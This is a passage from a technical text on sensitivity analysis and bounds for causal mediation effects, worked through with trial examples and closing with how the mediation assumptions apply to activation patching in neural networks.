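The E-value for the semaglutide trial covered only the link between waist size and later events. Imai and colleagues, who proved that sequential ignorability is enough to compute an indirect effect, also worked out what happens to that effect when the mediator part of the assumption fails. Their method needs a randomised treatment and linear regressions. The analyst then recalculates the indirect effect for each possible value of ρ (rho), a correlation that the data can't provide.

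### Two regressions and a correlation

Write A for the treatment, coded 1 or 0, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome. The linear models are

M = α₂ + β₂A + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃A + γM + ε₃

Here β₂ is the treatment's average effect on the mediator, γ is the change in the outcome for each unit of the mediator, β₃ is the direct effect, and α₂ and α₃ are intercepts. The error terms ε₂ and ε₃ stand for everything else that makes people differ on M and Y. The indirect effect is the product β₂γ. Psychologists have estimated mediation this way since Baron and Kenny popularised the method in 1986. Imai and colleagues proved that the product equals the NIE if sequential ignorability holds and the linear models are correct.

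Random assignment makes the regression estimate of β₂ trustworthy, but not that of γ. An unmeasured confounder of M and Y contributes to both ε₂ and ε₃, so the two errors become correlated. The sensitivity parameter is that correlation:

ρ = Corr(ε₂, ε₃)

Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is 0. The residuals of the fitted regressions can't show whether this holds, because least squares makes the outcome residuals uncorrelated with the mediator even when the true errors are correlated with it.

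To find γ for a given ρ, the analyst also fits the outcome model without the mediator. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = α₁ + β₁A + ε₁, where ε₁ = γε₂ + ε₃

Randomisation makes this regression trustworthy too. The data therefore supply σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and ρ̃ (rho-tilde), the correlation between them. In plain terms, ρ̃ is how strongly the mediator and the outcome go together among people who got the same treatment. The mediator's real effect produces some of that correlation and confounding produces the rest, so fixing ρ also fixes γ. The result is

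NIE(ρ) = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Imai and colleagues derive the formula by solving a quadratic, but there is a shorter derivation. The part of ε₁ that is uncorrelated with ε₂ is also the part of ε₃ that is uncorrelated with ε₂, so σ₁²(1 − ρ̃²) = σ₃²(1 − ρ²). This gives σ₃, the standard deviation of ε₃. Substituting σ₃ into the covariance of ε₁ and ε₂, ρ̃σ₁σ₂ = γσ₂² + ρσ₂σ₃, gives γ, and multiplying γ by β₂ gives the formula.

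### A small example

Suppose the treatment raises the mediator by 0.5, σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1, and ρ̃ is 0.4.

| ρ | σ₃ | γ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| −0.2 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Analysts usually present this as a plot of the indirect effect against ρ, with a confidence band. The curve slopes gently near ρ = 0 and steepens toward the ends, and the effect grows without limit as ρ approaches 1 or −1. An analyst who places no bounds on ρ therefore learns nothing about the indirect effect, even if the linear models are correct.

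The effect is zero exactly when ρ equals ρ̃, here 0.4. The analyst already has this correlation, so the tipping point for the estimate is easy to find. β₂ doesn't affect the tipping point. If the treatment had raised the mediator by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the indirect effect would be a tenth as large but would still vanish at 0.4. So a tipping point far from zero doesn't show that the treatment moves the mediator much. The confidence band does depend on how precisely the study estimated β₂, which is a reason to also report the ρ at which the interval first includes zero.

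The 2010 paper states that a negative estimate stays negative as long as ρ is below ρ̃, but this is true only if β₂ is negative. If β₂ is positive and the estimate is negative, as in the paper's own example, the estimate stays negative as long as ρ is above ρ̃.

### A news story about the Klan

The example is an experiment that Nelson, Clawson and Oxley published in 1997. They showed 136 students a local television newscast with a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. The story presented the rally as a matter of free speech to 67 students and as a threat to public order to the other 69. Students who saw the public-order version then rated public order 0.674 points more important and were 0.540 points less tolerant of the Klan's speeches and rallies. The researchers hypothesized that the story changed tolerance by changing how much students cared about public order.

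Assuming sequential ignorability, Imai and colleagues estimate an indirect effect of −0.510, with a 95% interval from −0.969 to −0.051. This is nearly all of the total effect of −0.540, whose interval includes zero. When they vary ρ, the indirect effect reaches zero at ρ = −0.68, and the interval includes zero when ρ is between −0.79 and −0.49. They conclude that the finding is relatively robust.

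We can check the −0.68 using the published means and standard deviations. Pooling the two groups gives σ₁ of about 1.98 and σ₂ of about 1.77. Dividing −0.510 by 0.674 gives γ = −0.76. Since ρ̃ equals γσ₂/σ₁ when ρ is 0, ρ̃ is −0.67, which matches within rounding.

The check also makes "relatively robust" less impressive. The tipping point is far from zero because students who cared more about public order were much less tolerant of the Klan, whichever newscast they saw. This correlation could arise because the attitude shaped tolerance or because some stable trait shaped both. In either case, a strong correlation moves the tipping point further from zero. Critics of the E-value complain that it only transforms the risk ratio, and the same complaint applies to the tipping point.

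The sign of ρ also shows the direction of the bias. Imai and colleagues worried about confounding by political ideology, because conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some instances more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Such a confounder pushes M and Y in the same direction, so ρ is positive and the true indirect effect is even more negative than the estimate, about −0.69 at ρ = 0.3. Ideology therefore can't explain the finding away in this case. Illness in the semaglutide trial would likewise make the estimate too small. A confounder that pushed M and Y in opposite directions would threaten the Klan study's finding. A general dislike of conflict might do this by making a student value order more and tolerate a rally less.

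### Restating ρ as variance explained

Few people have any intuition for a correlation between two error terms. Imai and colleagues therefore restate ρ in terms of a single confounder U that produces all of it:

ε₂ = λ₂U + ε₂′ and ε₃ = λ₃U + ε₃′

The coefficients λ₂ and λ₃ measure how strongly U affects each variable, and the remaining errors ε₂′ and ε₃′ are uncorrelated. Let R²\*_M be the share of the variance of ε₂ that U explains, and R²\*_Y the share of the variance of ε₃. Then

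ρ² = R²\*_M × R²\*_Y

and ρ is positive if U pushes the mediator and the outcome in the same direction, negative if it pushes them in opposite directions.

If U explains the same share of the leftover variance in both variables, that share equals the absolute value of ρ. Such a confounder would have to explain 68% of the leftover variance in both attitudes and tolerance, with opposite signs, to reduce the Klan estimate to zero. Explaining 49% of each would be enough for the interval to include zero. As with the E-value, a stronger association with one variable can compensate for a weaker association with the other. A confounder that explained all the leftover variance in tolerance would need to explain only 0.68², or 46%, of the leftover variance in attitudes to reduce the estimate to zero.

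The 2010 paper reports 27.7% for this last threshold, but its own identity gives 46% for a tipping point of −0.68. On this measure, the finding is more robust than the paper claims.

Shares of leftover variance are easy to confuse with shares of total variance, which is what an ordinary published R² measures. Multiplying a share of leftover variance by the fraction of variance that the fitted model leaves unexplained gives the share of total variance. The news story explains only about 4% of the variance in public-order attitudes, so 46% of the leftover variance is about 45% of the total. Story and attitudes together explain nearly half of the variance in tolerance, so 46% of the leftover variance is only about 25% of the total. Anyone who takes a confounder's R² from another study needs to know which share it measures.

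Researchers still report the tipping ρ. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how visual framing affects the perceived competence of congresswomen, lists the ρ at which each of its mediation effects would be zero. The mediation analysis had been labelled exploratory in advance.

### More than one mediator

Everything so far assumes the confounder came before the treatment, which excludes cases like diet during the semaglutide trial. Nelson and colleagues also measured how much students valued free speech. If the newscast changed how much they valued it too, and this affected both public-order attitudes and tolerance, the analysis with ρ would not cover the resulting confounding.

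Researchers with several mediators often analyse them as if none affected another. Imai and Yamamoto (2013), in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, replace this assumption with a weaker one. James Robins had shown that an analyst who has measured the second mediator may adjust for it and still compute the indirect effect through the first, provided that the treatment and the first mediator do not interact. This means that, for every person, the treatment's effect with the first mediator held fixed is the same at every value of that mediator. Imai and Yamamoto allow an interaction but start by assuming that it is equally large for everyone. Their sensitivity parameter is the standard deviation of the interaction across people, which the analyst increases from zero until the finding disappears.

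Unlike ρ, this parameter measures how much the interaction between treatment and mediator varies from person to person. The method still assumes that no unmeasured confounder of mediator and outcome remains after adjusting for the second mediator. A study with two related mediators and a suspected unmeasured confounder therefore has both the problem this parameter addresses and the one ρ addresses.

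Imai and Yamamoto reanalysed three political psychology experiments and found that the original conclusions depended heavily on treating the mechanisms as independent. In a well-known experiment, Brader, Valentino and Suhay found that negative news stories reduced support for immigration, and they treated anxiety and beliefs about harm as separate routes for this effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) points out that expecting immigration to do harm is likely to make people more anxious. Its reanalysis allows for this dependence and finds the same large total effect, which was to be expected because estimating a total effect requires no assumption about mediators.

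### Is a given ρ plausible?

Like an E-value, a tipping point of 0.4 can be calibrated against the covariates that the study did measure. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, adapt a method that Cinelli and Hazlett had developed for ordinary regression. With a randomised treatment, their correction is

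γ = γ̂ − (r_Y r_M / √(1 − r_M²)) × (s_Y / s_M)

where γ̂ is the ordinary regression estimate, and s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of the residuals from the fitted outcome and mediator regressions. The sensitivity parameters are partial correlations: r_M is the confounder's correlation with the mediator after accounting for treatment and covariates, and r_Y is its correlation with the outcome after accounting for the mediator as well. Their squares are shares of leftover variance. If nobody randomised the treatment, a third parameter describes the confounder's correlation with the treatment.

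Zhang and Ding summarise the result in a robustness value. This is the smallest share for which a confounder could bring the estimate to zero while explaining no more than that share of the variation in the treatment, the mediator or the outcome. For the small example it is about 0.35. Reading ρ as equal shares gave 0.40. The two values differ because Zhang and Ding measure the outcome share after removing what the mediator already explains.

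They apply the method to a survey of 364 people that tested whether good life events made people happier by making them more grateful. The indirect effect was 0.215 (0.131 to 0.299), with a robustness value of 0.27 for the estimate and 0.19 for the interval. For comparison, gratitude explained 25% of the variance in happiness that life events did not explain. But the survey recorded no covariates, so a confounder can be compared only with the variables already in the model. All three variables came from questionnaires, and a cheerful temperament that affected every answer might well account for a fifth of the variance in each variable.

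A study with covariates allows a more direct comparison between a hidden confounder and a measured one. Researchers randomly assigned students at a school in rural Peru to watch videos, one of which showed a doctor recommending iron pills. Zhang and Ding ask how much the doctor's video improved grades by reducing anaemia and improving cognitive function. They treat the two mediators as a single block, so they don't have to specify which affects the other, but they can't divide the effect between them. Gender was the strongest measured covariate. To bring the indirect effect to zero, a hidden confounder would have to explain at least 3.9 times as much of the variance in both the mediators and the outcome as gender did.

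However, the estimate was 0.138, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.293. Because the interval already includes 0, its robustness value is 0 before any confounding. Zhang and Ding present the case only as an illustration. The comparison also depends on the covariates, which were gender, class level, anaemia at the start, household income, electricity at home and the mother's education. They did not include earlier grades, which would probably predict both a cognitive score and later grades much better than gender does.

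Multiple hidden confounders are less of a problem here than they were for the E-value. Zhang and Ding prove that with one mediator or a randomised treatment, an analyst can treat them as a single confounder without loss of generality when computing the robustness value. With several mediators and no randomisation, this can overstate a result's robustness. In their simulations, allowing for more than one confounder lowered the robustness value of the indirect effect by about a quarter.

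Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, object that a single ρ flattens confounding that may differ between treatment arms, between mediator values and between kinds of people. They also drop the requirement that the models be linear. Their method has two dials. The first, k, is the largest share of the outcome's leftover variance that the confounder may account for, from 0 to 1. The second, g, is how far a person's mediator value may shift the odds on their confounder. At g = 1.1, no value of the confounder may be more than 1.1 times as common among people with a given mediator value as among similar people in the same arm. The bias within an arm is then at most

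s√(k(g − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome that remains after accounting for the mediator and covariates. Because the bias can enter through both arms, the indirect effect may be off by twice this amount.

Ohnishi and Li use data from the 265 respondents in the immigration experiment. They estimate that negative feelings carried an effect of 0.59 points on perceived harm, on a scale from 2 to 8, and that s averages 1.47. With k = 0.25 and g = 1.1, the possible error is about 0.46, so the effect stays positive. With k = 0.5 and the same g, the possible error is about 0.66, and the range includes zero. At g = 1.25, the range includes zero for every k they tried. The result looks fragile, but the calculation assumes that the bias takes its largest possible size everywhere and works in the worst direction in both arms, which a single real confounder might be unable to do.

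This calibration differs from Zhang and Ding's because k is a share of unexplained variance and no measured covariate is used for comparison. It gives the analyst a sensible unit but doesn't show whether a g of 1.1 is large. To judge that, someone would have to calculate k and g for a covariate the study measured.

The two reanalyses of the immigration data also order the variables differently. Ohnishi and Li model feelings as affecting perceived harm, while *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* models perceived harm as affecting anxiety. Varying ρ, k or g does not test the order. Imai and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in the Klan study, where another psychologist might think that opinions about the rally changed students' general attitudes.

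### What the linear model assumes

The formula for NIE(ρ) relaxes one assumption but keeps several others. It assumes that each extra point of the mediator has the same average effect on the outcome, whether from 2 to 3 or from 6 to 7. A yes-or-no outcome such as a heart attack does not fit that model well, and Imai and Keele worked out versions for such outcomes with Dustin Tingley. The formula also uses one ρ for everyone. Zhang and Ding note that the 2010 method assumes the error variance is the same at all values of the predictors, and they use the bootstrap to avoid that assumption. ρ was also not designed to describe random error in measuring the mediator.

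The basic model also assumes that treatment and mediator do not interact, so the indirect effect is the same whichever treatment is held fixed. Adding a product term κAM to the outcome model removes this assumption. The indirect effect is then β₂(γ + κ) with the treated condition fixed and β₂γ with the control condition fixed. In the Klan study, the estimates are −0.451 and −0.566, respectively. The difference was not significant (p = 0.238), and Imai and colleagues used the simpler model for their sensitivity analysis. With 136 students, however, the test could easily miss a real interaction. Their estimate without a linear model, with the public-order story fixed, was −0.374, and the interval included zero (−0.823 to 0.074).

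Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from assuming linear relationships. In an appendix, Imai and colleagues split the attitude and tolerance scores at their medians and repeat the sensitivity analysis without a parametric model. A very small departure from sequential ignorability is then enough to leave the sign of the effect undetermined. The comparison is not exact, because the two analyses measure departures on different scales and splitting the scores discards information. Even so, Imai and colleagues accept that a significant part of the apparent evidence could come from the model's assumed functional form.

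## Bounding an indirect effect without assuming away confounding

Some analysts drop the mediator part of sequential ignorability altogether instead of relaxing it by degrees. The data then give an interval for the indirect effect instead of a single number, which statisticians call partial identification. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) describes the calculation as a search for the smallest and largest values of the NIE's second term, E[Y(1, M(0))], that fit the data and the remaining assumptions. Here 1 is the treatment and 0 is the control. Only the second term needs this search, because the first, E[Y(1, M(1))], is the average outcome in the treated arm.

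### A worst case worked by hand

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people with back pain to coaching or to usual care. The mediator is whether a person exercises regularly, and the outcome is recovery within a year. These are invented results for every 100 people in each arm:

| | Coaching | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and recover | 24 | 5 |
| Exercise and don't recover | 16 | 5 |
| Don't exercise and recover | 12 | 15 |
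| Don't exercise and don't recover | 48 | 75 |

Under coaching, 60% of people who exercise recover, compared with 20% of those who don't. If sequential ignorability holds, coached people who exercised only as much as they would have under usual care would recover at a rate of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. The actual rate under coaching is 36%, so the indirect effect is 12 percentage points.

We can still bound the indirect effect if we allow any confounding between exercise and recovery. Only 10 people in 100 exercise under usual care, so at most 10 of the 60 coached people who don't exercise would have done so without coaching. For the other 50 or more, switching to their usual-care level of exercise changes nothing. So of the 60, at least 2 of the 12 who recovered would still recover, and at least 38 of the 48 who didn't recover still wouldn't. The missing recovery rate is therefore between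 2% and 62%, which puts the indirect effect between −26 and 34 points. Economists call this kind of interval a Manski bound, after Charles Manski. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, give a general formula for the tightest interval that randomised treatment alone can support, and it produces the same limits.

The interval includes zero, as it would with any numbers in the table. Perhaps exercise helps nobody, and people with milder back problems both exercise more and recover more. Randomising the coaching can't rule that out, so a trial that randomises only the treatment can never prove an indirect effect without a further assumption. By contrast, the worst-case interval for a direct effect may exclude zero, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) points out.

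Weaker assumptions than sequential ignorability can narrow the interval:

| Assumed in addition to randomised coaching | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −26 to 34 |
| Coaching stops nobody from exercising | −16 to 24 |
| Also, exercise stops nobody from recovering | 0 to 24 |
| Sequential ignorability | 12 |

If coaching stops nobody from exercising, the 60 coached people who don't exercise wouldn't have exercised under usual care either, so the 12 of them who recovered would still recover with exercise at its usual-care level. The next assumption raises the lower limit to zero by ruling out harm in advance, so that limit is not evidence that exercise helps. The upper limit of 24 is more informative, since a claim that exercise accounts for a 30-point gain would contradict the data.

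Real trials also produce wide intervals. Breum and colleagues analysed 530 infants from a trial that randomly assigned families to feed their babies peanuts or to avoid them. Avoidance raised the risk of peanut allergy by 11.8 points. The mediator was whether a ratio of two antibodies was above average at 60 months, and the estimated direct effect was 6.6 points. If we assume only randomisation, the direct effect could be anything from −32.2 to 41.3 points. Subtracting those limits from the total effect leaves −29.5 to 44.0 points for the indirect effect, before any allowance for sampling error. This interval may still be too narrow, because the calculation treats the mediator as unchanged for an infant who would be above average in both arms, even if the antibody levels would be quite different. Splitting the waist measurements in the semaglutide trial at 4 cm creates the same problem.

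### Two parameters for a hidden confounder

Most researchers don't believe that confounding is unlimited. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) lets the analyst limit the strength of the confounding with two risk ratios, without choosing a regression model. The confounder U may be one variable or many, but the treatment must not affect it.

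RR_UY is the largest risk ratio for the outcome between any two levels of U, among treated people with the same mediator value. RR_AU measures how unevenly U is distributed across the two arms among people with the same mediator value. Randomisation makes the arms alike overall, but they can still differ among people with the same mediator value. People who exercise without a coach probably have unusually mild back problems, while coaching also gets some people with worse problems to exercise. Mild cases will then be more common among exercisers in usual care than among those with a coach. Epidemiologists call this collider bias.

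The two ratios combine into a bias factor B by the same formula as before, with RR_AU in place of RR_EU and RR_UY in place of RR_UD. On the risk ratio scale, the direct effect is at least its estimate divided by B, and the indirect effect is at most its estimate multiplied by B.

Both limits come from the same unknown. Let p₀₀ be the risk under the control, p₁₁ the risk under the treatment, and p₁₀ the risk under the treatment with the mediator at its control value. Then

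direct effect = p₁₀ / p₀₀

indirect effect = p₁₁ / p₁₀

total effect = p₁₁ / p₀₀

Randomisation makes the estimates of p₀₀ and p₁₁ trustworthy, so confounding of mediator and outcome can bias only the estimate of p₁₀. If that estimate is too high by some factor, the estimated direct effect is too large by that factor and the estimated indirect effect is too small by the same factor, so the errors cancel in their product, the total effect. In the back-pain trial, the estimated direct effect is 1.2 and the estimated indirect effect is 1.5. If p₁₀ were really 30% instead of the estimated 24%, the true values would be 1.5 and 1.2, and the total would still be 1.8. On the difference scale, the errors cancel in the sum.

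Someone who claims that exercise mediates the benefit needs a lower limit on the indirect effect, but the 2016 theorems give only an upper one. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024) derive a lower limit in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*. They reverse the ratio in RR_AU, dividing each level's share in the control arm by its share in the treated arm. If B is computed from this reversed ratio, the indirect effect is at least the estimate divided by B.

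### The mediational E-value

An indirect effect estimated at 1.5 can therefore vanish only if B is at least 1.5. If the two ratios are equal, the ordinary E-value formula shows that each must be at least 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.37. *Mediational E-values* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2019) proposed this value, the mediational E-value, as an approximate sensitivity analysis. A confounder with both ratios below 2.37 can't explain away the effect. Even one with both ratios at 2.37 might not be enough, because Ding and VanderWeele's proof that their bound is attainable requires, among other things, that everyone in the control arm have the same mediator value.

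Smith and VanderWeele's approximation replaces the second ratio, RR_AU, with the confounder's association with the mediator. Few people could guess how unevenly back pain severity is distributed across treatment arms among those who exercise, but it is much easier to think about how strongly severity affects exercise. Smith and VanderWeele ran a numerical search to test whether the bound still held. Ding and VanderWeele had already cited Greenland's result that, in most settings but not all, the imbalance created by collider bias is smaller than either the treatment's or the confounder's association with the mediator, which makes the substitution safe in those settings.

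It can fail when the confounder affects the mediator in opposite directions in the two arms. Suppose 10% of people hate being told what to do. Under usual care they are three times as likely as others to exercise, but under coaching they are only a third as likely. They would then make up 25% of exercisers under usual care and 3.6% under coaching. The reversed RR_AU is 7, although the trait's association with exercise is only threefold in either arm. Treating an odds ratio or hazard ratio as a risk ratio also requires the usual conditions, which in practice means a rare outcome.

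The earlier figures give 2.04 events per 100 person-years on semaglutide, and 2.18 if waists had changed as they did on placebo. The indirect effect is a ratio of 0.93, or 1.07 inverted. Its mediational E-value is about 1.35, or about 1.1 for the confidence limit. The mediational E-value is lower than the 1.7 for the link between waist and events because the drug increased the share of people whose waists shrank by at least 4 cm by only 36 percentage points. The indirect effect is therefore much smaller than the difference in event rates between patients whose waists shrank that much and those whose waists did not.

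Published mediational E-values vary in how much they can support. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, a randomised trial in Australian schools, reports 1.29 for an indirect effect on sleep and warns that a fairly weak confounder could explain it. The warning is right, since 1.29 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.05. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* reports 1.92 for women, with 1.67 for the confidence limit, and considers this relatively high. But the treatment in that study is education, which was not randomised. Childhood poverty could affect schooling, working conditions and later health, and a mediational E-value does not fully account for a confounder that affects all three.

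### Sharper bounds

Ding and VanderWeele's lower limit for p₁₀ falls toward zero as B grows, even when the worst-case interval rules out such low values. Sjölander and Waernbaum combine the information from both methods. In their numerical example, p₁₀ is 0.81, and the lower limit is 0.44 with Ding and VanderWeele's method, 0.59 with the worst-case method and 0.65 with the combined method. The risk in the control arm was 0.54, which is below the worst-case limit, so there must be a direct effect, although the 2016 formula suggests that ratios of 2.13 could explain it away. An indirect effect can't be guaranteed this way, because it is always possible that the mediator does nothing.

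The improvement is usually small. Across a million simulated distributions with the true B supplied, the new lower limit was more than 20% closer to the truth in only 4% of cases, and the new upper limit in 8%. The formulas are long and apply only to a mediator with two levels. They are worth using when the analyst suspects strong confounding, which is when the older bounds perform worst.

Peña extends a two-parameter method to mediation, but it allows for confounding between treatment and outcome and assumes there is none between mediator and outcome. A randomised trial needs the opposite, because randomising the treatment rules out the first kind of confounding but not the second. Ohnishi and Li's method, with parameters k and g, is the closest equivalent to Ding and VanderWeele's for a difference in means. Its bound on the bias at each mediator value is also sharp, meaning no tighter bound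 is possible without further assumptions.

### When the treatment changes the confounder

A confounder that the treatment affects, like diet in the semaglutide trial, is harder to handle than one that existed before the trial, because measuring it does not solve the problem. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) lists having no such confounder, measured or unmeasured, among the usual requirements for natural effects.

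Suppose that coaching also improves sleep, so that 60% of people sleep well with coaching and 40% without. For simplicity, suppose too that under usual care exactly the good sleepers exercise, and that coached people recover only if they both exercise and sleep well. Coached people with their usual-care level of exercise would then recover only if they sleep well under both conditions. So p₁₀ is 40% if everyone who sleeps well without coaching also sleeps well with it, and 0 if coaching makes all of them sleep badly. We could not determine which value is right by collecting more data on sleep, because no trial observes the same person's sleep under both conditions at once. If we assume that coaching harms nobody's sleep, p₁₀ is 40%.

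Neither B nor the mediational E-value covers confounders that the treatment affects. The worst-case interval for the back-pain trial does, because it relied only on the randomisation of coaching. VanderWeele has worked on a separate sensitivity analysis for them. When the analyst has measured such a confounder and it takes a limited number of values, *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) shows how to compute bounds by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that satisfy a set of constraints.

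VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen change the estimand instead. They imagine giving each treated person a mediator value drawn at random from the values that similar people have under the control. This lets them compute the average outcome even when treatment affects a measured confounder. However, the result is no longer the NIE, which is defined using the mediator value each person would themselves have had under the control.

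### The cross-world assumption

Natural effects need one more assumption even when there is no confounding of the ordinary kind. For a treatment a and a different treatment a′,

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′)

among people with the same covariates. This cross-world assumption relates a person's outcome under one treatment to the same person's mediator under another. It is already part of sequential ignorability, which allows the two treatments to differ.

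In the back-pain trial, suppose a second experiment randomised exercise among coached people and confirmed that 60% recover with exercise and 20% without. We would still not know whether the 10% who exercise under usual care would recover anyway. If all of them would recover under coaching without exercise but not with it, p₁₀ is 10%. If they would all recover only with exercise, p₁₀ is 30%. The indirect effect therefore lies between 6 and 26 points, and the cross-world assumption narrows this range to a single value, 12 points. For the peanut trial, the equivalent calculation puts the direct effect between just below zero and roughly 25 points.

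No experiment on people can check the assumption, because each person gets one treatment at a time. Ding and VanderWeele call it fundamentally untestable, even when researchers can randomise both treatment and mediator. Researchers could observe both conditions by giving someone placebo one year and the drug the next, but they would have to assume that the person's responses don't change between years.

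One way around this is to define separable effects, which apply to a treatment that can be split into components. If one component of semaglutide acted only through waist size and another acted only in other ways, a four-arm trial could give patients both components, either one alone, or neither. Breum and colleagues show that when the mediator and outcome share unmeasured confounders, the worst-case bounds for separable effects are identical to those for natural effects. They advise choosing whichever type of effect answers the research question. According to 2020 slides from ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, separability is rarely justified. Semaglutide is a single molecule, and it is hard to see how anyone would divide it this way.

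### A bound, a plot or a number

Breum and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate of a natural effect with two intervals, one that drops only the cross-world assumption and one that also allows unmeasured confounding. In the back-pain trial, the estimate is 12 points, the first interval is 6 to 26, and the second is −26 to 34, so the sign of the effect depends on ruling out confounding. A worst-case interval makes sense when nobody can say anything credible about the confounders, or when the claim concerns a direct effect that might hold even in the worst case.

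A single number such as 2.37 is useful for comparing many indirect effects or deciding which deserve more work. Like an ordinary E-value, it should be reported with the value for the confidence limit.

When there is a specific confounder to worry about, a plot or table over the parameters is better. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* plots its estimates against ρ and finds that they reach zero at about 0.10. The plots add little there, since all three confidence intervals included zero with no confounding at all. For a ratio of 1.5, the lower limits on the indirect effect are:

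| | RR_UY = 1.5 | RR_UY = 2 | RR_UY = 3 | RR_UY = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR_AU = 1.2 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| RR_AU = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| RR_AU = 2 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| RR_AU = 3 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

With RR_AU at 1.2, the confounder cannot explain away the effect, however strongly it affects the outcome, because B can never exceed the smaller of the two ratios. The figure of 2.37 does not show this. In Ding and VanderWeele's example, a genetic variant raises the risk of lung cancer, partly by making people smoke more. The direct effect was 1.72 (1.34 to 2.21), which has an E-value of 2.83. But the variant affects smoking only weakly, so they suggest that RR_AU is probably no more than 1.40. A confounder would then have to multiply the risk of cancer by 8.93 to bring the confidence limit down to 1. They give a threshold of 11.47 for bringing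 the estimate itself down to 1, but by their formula no confounder would be strong enough, since B could not exceed 1.40.

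## Which mediation assumptions hold inside a network, and which fail

When a bystander gives CPR to someone whose heart has stopped, part of the benefit may come from restarting the circulation before the patient reaches hospital. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* estimates the size of that part under four assumptions. The first three are that no unmeasured confounder affects both CPR and the outcome, both CPR and the return of circulation, or both the return of circulation and the outcome. The fourth is that CPR does not affect any confounder of the return of circulation and the outcome. According to the study, heart rhythm violates the fourth assumption, because it is first recorded after compressions have begun and they may have changed it.

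The same list can be checked against a patching experiment, where most of it either holds by construction or turns out to be unnecessary.

### A fixed pair of prompts

Repeating a run on a fixed pair of prompts gives the same logits, apart from rounding. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the network as a deterministic causal model in which the prompt is the only outside influence. The experimenter controls both the prompts and the mediator, so no confounder remains.

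| Assumption | Semaglutide trial | Patching with a fixed pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing confounds treatment and outcome | Randomisation ensures it | The experimenter chooses both prompts |
| Nothing confounds treatment and mediator | Randomisation ensures it | The experimenter chooses both prompts |
| Nothing confounds mediator and outcome | The data can't test it | The experimenter sets the mediator |
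| Treatment affects no confounder of mediator and outcome | Diet probably violates it | Every head violates it, but the calculation doesn't need it |
| Cross-world assumption | No experiment can test it | The patched run gives Y(a, M(a′)) directly |
| Every mediator value can occur | The data can partly check it | The experimenter can write in any value, even one that never occurs naturally |

The nearest equivalent for people is a crossover design, in which the same person might take a placebo one year and the drug the next. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) warns that in survey experiments this design requires the strong assumption that answering one set of questions doesn't change how people answer the next. A network with fixed weights keeps nothing from one run to the next, so an earlier run can't affect a later one.

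In the fourth row, the variable that breaks the assumption is called a recanting witness. It lies on both the path through the mediator and a path around it, like diet in the semaglutide trial. Computing Y(a, M(a′)) would require the same person's diet to take its value on the drug where it affects the arteries directly, and its value on placebo where it affects the waist. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, in a causal graph without hidden variables, data can identify the effect along a chosen path only if that path has no recanting witness, a result that *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) works through a case with four paths from treatment to outcome, where a recanting witness makes two of the four effects impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

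Transformers such as GPT-2 have a recanting witness for every component. Each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. The stream just before a head therefore affects the model's output both through that head and by continuing past it to later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues build their argument on this fact. But in a network, unlike in a patient, an experimenter can give the head one version of the stream and the rest of the model another, so the recanting witness no longer prevents anyone from computing the effect. The experimenter must still choose which version the rest of the model gets, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

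Exact patching effects therefore don't need an E-value or a ρ. An E-value calculated by converting a head's effect into a risk ratio would describe a confounder that can't exist, and ρ is zero because the experimenter set the mediator's value. Fast methods that estimate patching effects from gradients introduce approximation error rather than confounding, and running the exact patch reveals how large that error is.

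### Where confounding returns

Much of the evidence about networks is observational. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an accurate probe doesn't show that the layer causes refusal. Earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. This is ordinary confounding, and regressing a logit difference on a head's natural activations across many prompts has the same problem. Researchers who have access to the weights should usually intervene on the layer instead. Sensitivity analysis is more useful when they can observe only the model's outputs.

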